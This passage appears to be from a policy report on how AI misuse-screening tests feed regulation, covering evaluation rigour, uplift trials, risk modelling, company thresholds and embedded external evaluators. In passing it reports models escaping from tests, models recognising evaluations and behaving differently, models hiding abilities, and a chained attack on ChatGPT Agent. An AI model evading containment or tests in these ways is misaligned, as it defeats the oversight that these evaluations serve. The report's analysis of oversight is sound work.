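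More access also creates security risks, because an attacker would want a version without safeguards. The Code directs companies to take precautions and requires evaluators to have their own security procedures. After models escaped from tests in 2026, US agencies added guidance on containing them. Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation, such as confirming that a model is contained before it resumes work. CAISI developed the practices under its new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

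A reviewer can check access and time fairly easily by comparing what the evaluators requested with what they received and when. A statement that the evaluators "had access to the model" would not be enough.

### A report that outsiders can assess

Most people who rely on an assessment, including judges, will see only the report, so it must contain enough information for an outsider to dispute its conclusion. For each red-team exercise, the NIST draft recommends that developers record the risk and the goal, the team's members, resources, access and time, and the team's own view of the outcome. For capability tests, it recommends an analysis of how the tasks relate to the feared misuse and where that link is uncertain.

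STREAM addresses the same need in system cards and similar reports, and is meant to help outsiders judge whether a chemical or biological test was rigorous. A report that meets this standard would show what the test measured, how the testers brought out the model's abilities, how people performed on the same tasks, and how the developer drew its conclusion from the results. A developer can still meet the standard with a weak test by reporting it clearly, though the report would help a reviewer find the weakness.

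Under the EU Code, the AI Office receives the full Model Report. The public gets a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the company can omit from it sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. Withholding dangerous details makes sense, but scientists outside the AI Office may then be unable to check a result, so the office needs enough expertise to do so itself.

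### Formal standards and accreditation

Formal standards could turn these criteria into rules that regulators in different countries recognise. In the EU, a harmonised standard would carry more legal weight than the Code. But so far the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have concentrated on the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants.

International standards work is also general. NIST has outlined a standard on testing and evaluating AI, which it plans to hand over to the international standards bodies ISO and IEC as a starting point. Because methods are changing quickly, the outline describes how an organisation should choose its tests rather than recommending specific methods. After handing over the draft, NIST will have no more influence on the final text than a typical contributor.

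The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) asked for an appendix on advanced general-purpose AI, because its risks require practices that matter less for narrower systems. Without such guidance, a developer could meet the standard while learning little about whether its model helps people build weapons. Companies can already obtain certification under ISO/IEC 42001, but that standard covers how an organisation manages AI, and certification doesn't establish that a particular misuse test was sound.

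Accreditation would provide a check on the organizations that test the models. Under ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories, an accreditation body examines a laboratory's staff, methods, records and impartiality. The laboratory must know how uncertain its measurements are and compare its results with those of other laboratories. Accreditation covers only particular kinds of tests, so a laboratory accredited for cybersecurity testing could not claim that its biology tests were accredited too.

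For AI, an accreditation body could give several laboratories the same model with a hidden ability and see which find it. This would test skill at elicitation more directly than asking whether evaluators have PhDs. The think tank interface has called on the AI Office to create an accreditation scheme for evaluators, arguing that it would ensure competence and independence and make developers more willing to share information.

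Accreditation works best when there is an accepted method to check laboratories against. Such a method seems achievable for a fixed set of hacking tasks, but much harder for expert red-teaming, where the method changes with each model. An accredited laboratory could also carry out a test correctly and still measure the wrong thing. Accreditation would let a regulator spend less time checking who ran a test and more time judging whether the result supports the developer's conclusion.

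### Would fixed standards go out of date?

The main objection to writing these criteria into law is that they would soon be obsolete. OpenAI's biology questions and UK AISI's simulated network both show how quickly models can catch up with a test. A statute that named either test might still require it long after every new model passed, taking developers' time away from better tests. The Frontier Model Forum calls its account of good practice a "snapshot" and argues that any method that rigorously links evidence to a conclusion about safety may be equally valid.

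If the rules allow any rigorous method, a developer can't be sure the regulator will accept its method until after using it. Officials had no published standard when they suspended Claude Fable 5, for example. Vague rules also make it easier for a company to defend a weak assessment by claiming that its experts considered the method adequate. If each developer uses a different method, a regulator will struggle to tell whether one model is more dangerous than another.

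Some of these criteria will go out of date faster than others, though. Ten failures in ten attempts will leave the same statistical uncertainty in 2030 as now. Evaluators will still need independence, and developers will still have a reason to choose convenient thresholds after seeing the results. But question sets, computing budgets and elicitation techniques change quickly. A law could therefore set the lasting requirements and let a regulator update the technical ones in numbered versions, with each assessment judged by the version in force when testing began.

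The EU has part of this structure in Article 55 and the Code. According to the European Commission, a taskforce of signatories, chaired by the AI Office, works towards applying the Code consistently. But the EU has no agreed minimum for the quantities that decide many cases, such as the number of attempts or the effort spent on elicitation. Any published minimum might tempt developers to do no more than it requires. A regulator could reduce this problem by also requiring further investigation whenever a score is still rising or a result is close to the threshold.

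## Do screening results answer the questions the law asks?

Screening results answer these questions only in part. A test shows what a model did on a set of tasks, but most of the laws are about risk, which also depends on who would misuse the model, whether they would succeed and how much harm they would do. The table compares the finding each of three regimes requires with the evidence that tests supply.

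| Regime | Finding the regime asks for | What tests deliver |
|---|---|---|
| European Union (AI Act and Code of Practice) | Whether the model's systemic risk is acceptable | Benchmark scores, completion rates in simulated attacks, results of uplift trials, expert opinions |
| California (SB 53) | The developer's own assessment of catastrophic risk | The same kinds of evidence, compared with thresholds the developer chose |
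| US federal government (Executive Order 14409) | Whether the model has "advanced cyber capabilities" above a classified threshold | Scores on a classified hacking benchmark |

The federal order's question is the closest to one a test can answer, because a hacking benchmark measures hacking ability fairly directly. California asks a large developer to assess catastrophic risk and publish a summary, so an honest report can satisfy the law even if the size of the risk remains unknown. The EU's question is the hardest, because a company that signs the Code must estimate how likely and how serious the harm is, then decide whether that risk is acceptable. No test can settle whether it is acceptable, because that depends on how much risk other people should have to bear.

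### Do common benchmarks cover the right dangers?

Developers' public reports rely heavily on general benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort the 194,955 questions in six such benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies listed in the EU's Code. They first compared the model's labels with those of human experts on a sample of 597 questions.

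The questions reviewed included 31 on offensive hacking and 17 on CBRN weapons, together about one in 4,000. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research. More than 100,000 tested a model's tendency to state falsehoods.

The study reports 88.2% coverage for harmful manipulation, one of the Code's four specified risks, but it defines coverage loosely. It counts hallucination as a component of manipulation, and it counts most factual questions as tests of hallucination because a model can get them wrong. An ordinary exam question can therefore count towards coverage of manipulation, even though it was never meant to measure that risk.

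The findings on weapons and hacking are also limited because the six benchmarks don't include the specialised tests developers use for these dangers. The study's survey of company reports lists SecureBio's tests among OpenAI's and Anthropic's evaluations, but the count leaves them out. The number of questions is also a crude measure, since a few hundred hard questions written by virologists can reveal more than thousands of easy ones. The study therefore doesn't show that developers neglect the risks of weapons and cyberattacks. But a company that gave the AI Office only its general benchmark scores would have provided almost no evidence about either risk.

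### From a score to uplift

Specialised tests cover the right dangers, and models now do very well on them. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites a result in which the leading model beat 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The next legal question is whether a model with such a score makes people better at laboratory work.

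The best evidence comes from a randomised trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biology-related fields. For eight weeks, 76 worked with the internet alone, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

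The volunteers had five tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three central tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that is not known to cause disease. Volunteers had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions on how to reach it. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial, but the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

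Four of the 77 people who had models (5.2%) completed all three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 who didn't (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting novices' success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

The interval is wide because far fewer people succeeded than the researchers had expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Given how few people succeeded without models, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. This comparison therefore does not show that the models gave no uplift.

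Other results suggest that the models helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with models also got further in the remaining tasks, and at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people succeeded with models than without. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers combined results from all five tasks and estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% chance of containing the true value under their statistical model, was 0.74 to 2.62.

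The upper end of that interval is useful to a regulator because it indicates that a fivefold or tenfold improvement is unlikely for novices doing this kind of task with these models. This finding doesn't apply to trained biologists or to later models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues got a very different result when novices worked at a computer. On eight sets of biology questions and problems, people with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert comparison. The study was small, with ten people without a science background answering the written questions and another 47 with technical training working on the programming tasks, usually one each.

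The two studies are compatible, because one measured answers and the other measured laboratory work. A novice who gets a wrong answer from a model may not notice until an experiment fails. In the laboratory trial, models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Four in ten people with models never uploaded a picture. In the computer study, models working alone often did better than novices working with them, which also suggests that many people did not know how to use the models well.

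Some of these obstacles may disappear as models improve and people get used to using them. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and no randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. A developer assessing a new model in December 2026 therefore has to decide how much of the trial's result still applies.

Expert opinion doesn't reliably fill this gap. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and generalists with a record of accurate forecasts, to predict the trial's results. The median prediction was that 27% of people with models would complete the central tasks, about five times the actual figure. The virologists did worst, with a median prediction of 40%. They also overestimated the group without models, so they had probably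 forgotten how hard laboratory work is for beginners, as well as expecting too much of the models.

### From uplift to an attacker's chance of success

An attack usually takes several steps, and it fails if any essential step fails. The chance of success is therefore the product *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ, where each *p* is the chance of completing a step once the earlier ones are done. If an attack has four steps, with chances of 20%, 50%, 10% and 10%, the attacker's overall chance is 0.1%. If Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, doubled the chance of completing the first, the overall chance would double to 0.2%. Even if Heron made the first step certain, the overall chance would be only 0.5%, because the later steps would still be difficult.

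This matters most in biology, where models help mainly with information. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that existing tests focus on planning and knowledge. The later stages of an attack depend more on materials and practical skill, and some have no agreed AI test. A model can therefore score high on the early steps even if an attacker using it would be very unlikely to succeed.

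They also point out that such calculations can understate the danger if a developer tests only one method of completing a step and multiplies its success rate through the whole chain. An attacker may have several methods, and the chance that at least one works is higher than the chance for any single one. If two independent methods each have a 10% chance of working, the attacker has a 19% chance of completing the step.

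The Active Site trial covers only part of the chain, because volunteers did not have to obtain a laboratory or materials and completed separate tasks instead of one continuous project. Estimates for the rest of the chain must be based on judgement.

An attack's chance of success also depends on who attempts it. In his study of open-weight models, James Zhang argues that evaluators often don't specify the attacker. He recommends defining six characteristics before testing: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. An amateur with eight weeks and a well-funded team with three years could get the same uplift from a model but have very different chances of success. A regulator can't distinguish between the two from a report that gives only the uplift.

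In cybersecurity, testers can run a whole attack, so the gap is smaller. Anterola and colleagues use Claude Mythos Preview's six successes in ten attempts on UK AISI's simulated network as a rough measure of its chance of success, though they acknowledge that this is not a direct estimate for real crime. They also calculate the chance of success step by step, using figures from a ransomware study. Changing their assumptions about two steps raised the overall chance from about 5% to about 12%.

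### From success to expected harm

Once researchers have estimated an attack's chance of success, they can estimate expected harm (*E*), the average harm per year over many possible outcomes. The basic equation is *E* = *N* × *P* × *h*, where *N* is the number of attacks attempted in a year, *P* is the chance that an attack succeeds and *h* is the harm from a successful attack. The expected harm due to AI is *E* with AI minus *E* without it.

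Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 attacks of a certain kind each year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If Heron led to 1,200 attempts and raised the success rate to 3%, the expected harm would rise by $16 million to $36 million. A capability test might help estimate the 3%, but it can't show how many people would try or how much damage they would do.

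*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing to state espionage. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), explains the procedure. Researchers define a scenario, break it into parts, and estimate the risk without AI. They then choose benchmarks as indicators of a model's ability and ask experts how each level of performance would change each part of the scenario. Finally, a computer draws many combinations of values from the experts' ranges to produce a range for the total risk.

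The resulting numbers are very uncertain. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team approached gave estimates for one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. That scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert. For the other eight scenarios, the team had a language model play the part of several experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

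In the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimates of the increase in risk were in some cases more than ten times as high as the simulated experts'. The two groups mostly agreed about the chance of completing each step, but disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage, which tests of a model don't measure. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They publish the numbers so that experts can see where they disagree with each other, which is harder when a company only describes a risk as "moderate".

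Anterola and colleagues went further and compared an estimate with the figures in SB 53. Starting from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, they calculated that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview could add about $68 billion a year. This figure is proportional to the starting estimate, so the interval alone gives a range of about $14 billion to $136 billion.

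About $50 billion of the $68 billion comes from phishing and other common crimes, and the calculation assumes that defenders get no benefit from AI. The researchers show that about $18 billion would remain even if better defences cancelled out all the added harm from common crimes. But the total can't be compared directly with the $1 billion threshold in California's SB 53, as they acknowledge. The threshold applies to damage from a single incident, while their total covers a year of mostly small ones. A model could therefore cause $68 billion of extra fraud without creating a catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

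The effectiveness of safeguards is also uncertain. To bring the estimated harm below $1 billion, a developer would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have with a public model. Anterola and colleagues had no measurements to support the values they chose for how much different kinds of restricted access would achieve. A regulator would need to know how often banned users get through identity checks and how often monitoring misses an attack, and a jailbreak test covers only part of this.

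For biology, Anterola and colleagues found the evidence too limited to calculate expected harm. Parry and colleagues instead asked people to forecast the chance that humans would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median forecast was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% after people learned the trial's results. If a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the forecasters would put the chance at 0.7%. They therefore expected that much of the uplift in the laboratory would not carry over to an actual outbreak.

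Another survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, polled 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models reached several hypothetical capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The two surveys asked about different conditions, so the twofold and fivefold increases aren't directly comparable. Parry and colleagues' forecasters also disagreed with one another. A quarter initially put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. So a developer could find a respectable expert to support almost any conclusion about whether the risk was acceptable.

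### Why developers say they "cannot rule out" a danger

When a model passes a rule-out test, the developer can't tell whether the model has the dangerous capability or the test was too easy. Several tests are now saturated, meaning the best models score close to the maximum. Anterola and colleagues excluded Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, from their list of useful indicators because models already solved about 93% of it.

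A developer learns very little from a saturated test about whether a model is dangerous. Suppose one new model in ten has a dangerous capability, and every model that has it passes the test. If only 20% of models without it pass, a pass raises the chance that a model has the capability from 10% to about 36%. If 80% of them pass, the chance rises only to about 12%. The developer then can't rule the capability out, but has hardly any more reason than before to believe the model has it.

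Developers have usually taken precautions when results were inconclusive. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High capability in biology in 2025 while stating that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model met the threshold. Anthropic had made a similar provisional decision about Claude Opus 4 that May. Models also sometimes recognise a test and behave differently, which makes a reassuring result harder to trust.

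Taking a precaution while a question remains open is different from making a finding that answers it. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in GPT-6 Astra. It had a good reason to tighten security then, but it made no finding until it designated the model as Critical in September.

A law that ignored the difference could cause two problems. If regulators treated every precautionary rating as an admission of danger, companies would have a reason to stop giving such ratings, and the most cautious companies would suffer first. Also, if regulators required only that a company take the precautions in its own policy, nobody would have to find out how large the danger was. Without at least a rough estimate, neither the company nor the regulator can judge whether the safeguards are strong enough.

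### Anthropic's thresholds and Mythos 5

Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 covers significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds. CB-2 covers help to more capable attackers, such as a team with expert support and moderate resources, and also requires the potential for damage "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19".

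Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic nevertheless judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. Both can be true, because a model could help an expert team a great deal without making a disaster worse than COVID-19 possible. But no test measures a model's potential to cause such a disaster, so Anthropic had to rely on judgement for the deciding part of the threshold.

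Anthropic had already found its own wording difficult to apply. According to Anterola and colleagues, it conceded in the April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that "many models already" provide significant help if the CB-2 wording is read literally. Anthropic argued that this reading does not match the risk its policy is meant to address, and said it would probably revise the text. It also found it hard to be confident whether a model crosses CB-1, though it continued to treat Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview as having crossed it.

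At the lower threshold, Anthropic was cautious and assumed a danger it had not established. At the upper threshold, it concluded that a model that gives experts significant help had not crossed it. Both decisions may have been sensible, but a regulator could not have worked out either from the test scores. The policy doesn't specify in advance which results would count as crossing a threshold. It calls for a "compelling argument" that the model does not significantly increase the likelihood of individuals or small teams causing catastrophic harm. A court enforcing the policy under SB 53 would first have to decide what makes an argument compelling.

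In cybersecurity, similar results have had different consequences at different companies. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both completed UK AISI's simulated corporate attack in spring 2026. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High, which led to further safeguards under its policy. Anthropic had dropped the cyber category from its policy that February, as Anterola and colleagues note, so Mythos Preview crossed no formal threshold even though it did better on the test. Anthropic restricted the model anyway, but a law that only enforced its policy would not have required it to.

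### What would acting on imperfect evidence require?

Defenders of regulation can reply that the law rarely requires certainty. Regulators approve medicines before they know every rare side effect, and civil courts usually decide what is more likely than not. Murray and colleagues point out that nuclear power and aviation moved gradually from describing risks in words to estimating them in numbers. A government that waited for reliable data on AI-assisted biological attacks would have to wait until attacks had happened.

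This is a good reply to anyone who wants proof of harm before any rule applies. But misuse screening mostly lacks rules on what someone has to prove, how convincingly, and who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The law normally specifies these when it acts on weak evidence elsewhere.

The simplest improvement would be for the law to require a finding that tests can provide. Anterola and colleagues propose requiring stronger safeguards once a model can complete the whole simulated corporate attack within 100 million tokens in a fixed test set-up. They argue that this rule would make sense even if all their estimates of financial harm were wrong, because no model before 2026 had completed the attack. A regulator could check the result without predicting how many criminals would use the model.

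Their statistical wording needs revising, though. They would apply the rule when the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate is above zero, so that the outcome doesn't depend on a single lucky attempt. But with the interval they chose, one success in ten attempts puts the lower end at about 0.25%, so a single success would trigger the rule. That may be the right outcome, since a model that has completed the attack once can evidently do it, but a regulator should then write the rule as "at least one success". The rule would also need replacing once every new model met it.

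A capability rule can't cover everything, particularly in biology, so the law would also have to decide who has the burden of proof when test results are inconclusive. A finding of "we cannot rule it out" counts against release if the developer must show that the risk is acceptable, but it does little to help a government that must show the model is dangerous. The EU currently uses both approaches. A company that signs the Code has to justify its release decision, while the Commission has to justify any request for measures against a systemic risk. The company and the Commission could therefore look at the same inconclusive tests and each conclude that the other had not made its case.

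How strong the evidence needs to be should also depend on what the government wants to do. An unresolved warning may justify a short pause for a hosted model, but a permanent ban would need better evidence. The release of an open-weight model can't be reversed, so the government could reasonably ask for more evidence of safety before publication, even if the estimate of harm is rough.

Finally, a developer would have to show how it reasoned from the test score to the help an attacker would get, then to the attacker's chance of success, and then to the likely harm. For each step, it could give a range, explain where the range came from, and say whether it was a measurement, an expert's estimate or a precautionary assumption. A regulator could then challenge a specific assumption, such as the use of a trial of 2025 models to assess one released in late 2026, and ask for a new study if the answer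 would change the decision.

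## Who can check a developer's assessment?

Government institutes, nonprofits and a few companies check developers' assessments, mostly on terms the developers set. Some test the model themselves, and others review the developer's tests. Regular audits of whether developers follow their safety frameworks have hardly begun, although California can already fine a large developer for violating its framework.

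### Testing, reviewing and auditing

Suppose the developer of Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, reports that Heron crossed the biology threshold but is safe to release with new safeguards. A tester would ask Heron its own biology questions and try to get past the safeguards. A reviewer would read the developer's report and the data behind it, and judge whether they support the conclusion. An auditor would check whether the developer did what its framework required, such as finishing the safeguards before release. The developer could pass one check and fail another. For example, its assessment could be accurate even if it released Heron before finishing the safeguards.

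Testing is the best-established form of outside check. UK AISI and CAISI test models with public money, while SecureBio, Irregular and METR do so from outside government. METR, a nonprofit, announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* acknowledges that AI companies have also given METR computing credits.

Outside testers can find problems that developers miss. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, and a shorter test might have ended with that conclusion. After further work, CAISI combined the flaws with another technique into an attack that succeeded about half the time.

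The developer may still control what the public learns. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release, OpenAI provided the final version, a "railfree" version and the model's unedited written reasoning. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish its summary.

Not all reviewers see the same material. For its review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions (METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026)). METR expected Anthropic to change the public report in response. A reviewer with this kind of material can find a bad argument, but is less likely to discover a capability that the developer never tested for.

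METR's reviews of Anthropic have covered sabotage by AI models and the automation of AI research. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter of Anthropic's August report on chemical and biological weapons, a topic closer to misuse screening.

Most regular compliance audits have not yet begun. Illinois will require them from 2028, and the companies that signed the White House Accord have until 31 December 2026 to hire an external auditor. Until then, outsiders mostly have to compare a company's promises with what it publishes about its conduct, as the Midas Project did. A lawsuit can force a company to disclose more. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

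### How much access does a tester need?

The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term precisely. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) try to define it more precisely. They separately consider access to the model, information about it and time for the evaluation, then combine these into three levels, each of which includes everything in the one before.

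| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Answers and written reasoning; earlier checkpoints; versions that don't refuse; classifiers on or off | Topics in the training data, instructions given to the model, details of safeguards, statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Further training on the evaluator's data; the probabilities the model assigns to possible words | How the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 business days | Large gains in capability |
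| AL3 | The model's internal calculations; full access to its classifiers | Detailed contents of the training data; full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Releases that depend on the result |

Seeing probabilities makes some tests more precise. Suppose Heron would choose the right answer to a multiple-choice question 30% of the time. A tester who sees only its answers would need hundreds of attempts to estimate this rate precisely. With access to the probabilities, the tester could read off the 30% directly. This helps much less with a long hacking task, where success depends on thousands of words and actions.

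The deepest access might help testers detect a model that is hiding its abilities. Researchers have had some success doing this with open models, but Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried it with a closed one.

Evaluators have often had much less time than any of these levels allows. Those who tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had access for about a week. The study still equates AL1, which allows 20 business days, with current "best practice" under the Code, so this label seems to reflect the Code's wording more than what companies do. Extra information can't fully make up for lost time, because evaluators need time to read and use it.

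Charnock and colleagues think companies could provide AL2 today. They acknowledge that they relied on public reports, so companies may already give more access than was publicly reported. They also acknowledge that others may read the Code differently.

### Are company frameworks precise enough to audit?

An auditor can check a promise only if it is clear what would count as breaking it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rates twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. The paper gives quotations, reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores.

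Of the twelve companies, Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Most companies could improve a great deal by copying their competitors, but one that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would still score only 54%.

All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. An auditor would struggle to show that a company had broken a promise worded this way. Seven of the twelve also scored zero on internal audit, so an outside auditor might have little work to build on.

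The scores have limits, as Stelling and colleagues explain. They measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what the companies do, and companies get credit for making a commitment, regardless of its quality. Scoring also involves judgement. The criteria come from a framework that one of the raters, Siméon Campos, helped propose, so someone with a different idea of good risk management could rank the companies differently. Anthropic has also changed its policy since it was scored.

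The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a later and broader safety rating, again gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, but ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its work with external testers. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, even though Mistral has signed the EU's Code.

### Embedded evaluators: the promise and the practice

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with "employee-like access". *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes his proposal, under which they would check that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. They would therefore do auditing as well as testing. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

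Anthropic and OpenAI were reportedly less open in negotiations. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report, cites two people familiar with the talks who said that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

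Ten days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun work inside the company. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems similar to what Anthropic's own risk teams have. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or, in general, the models' design. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, but Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company as saying it "cannot veto publication". METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the removed information.

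METR has the highest of three tiers of access and can publish without Anthropic's approval. Evaluators in the middle tier can too, but they get less information. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. SecureBio, which checks Anthropic's work on biological weapons risks, is in the lowest tier, though Anthropic may expand its rights later.

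OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out their terms:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether safeguards would detect it.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
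- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended.
- Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

These projects are useful, but they fall short of Altman's promise because they are temporary and none is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve the outside team's members and choose which employees they interview. Apollo can't publish what it learns from those interviews unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

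Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also criticised the terms. They had been closely involved in METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in, and according to thezvi, OpenAI said it dismissed them over information they had shared with outsiders. They may have a grievance, but the published terms support their view that the access is not employee-level.

OpenAI's first four assessments focus on how models behave during training and internal use. None of them covers OpenAI's biology tests or its decision about who may use a model's hacking abilities. Adding embedded evaluators would therefore not necessarily increase scrutiny of misuse screening.

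### Are there enough qualified auditors?

The Accord's six signatories all need auditors at once, and a few small organisations already do much of the specialist work. METR works with Anthropic and OpenAI, and tested internal models from Google and Meta for its first Frontier Risk Report.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, he says auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. A team of six can interview staff but can't examine everything at a frontier developer. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs calls METR's team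 at Anthropic "a pilot".

The three outside researchers in the Hugging Face inquiry had six days on site in total and too much material to analyse themselves. According to Mother Jones, they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers.

The shortage is probably less severe for compliance audits. A consultancy can check whether a committee met, whether staff finished a required test before release, and who approved an exception. Anthropic has already brought in Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture. But an auditor without biological expertise couldn't judge whether the required test was any good. There is also no agreed standard for a rigorous AI audit.

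Conflicts of interest further reduce the supply of evaluators. Anthropic's rules exclude evaluators that own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally, but they don't cover personal ties. SE Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify it. The law professor Lilian Edwards told Krywko that placing auditors alongside employees was likely to lead to "cultural capture". Embedding auditors therefore gives them the access to employees that Chiodo wants, but also makes it harder for them to criticise those employees.

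Commercial interests can create similar problems. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Anthropic compares its system to banking supervision, in which examiners work inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect (Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). A regulator sends the bank examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR and could end the arrangement.

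### The government as evaluator

Government evaluators don't depend on a developer's fees, and those with security clearances can compare a model's abilities with classified knowledge of real weapons and attacks. But someone also needs to check the government's work, and Executive Order 14409 provides little outside scrutiny.

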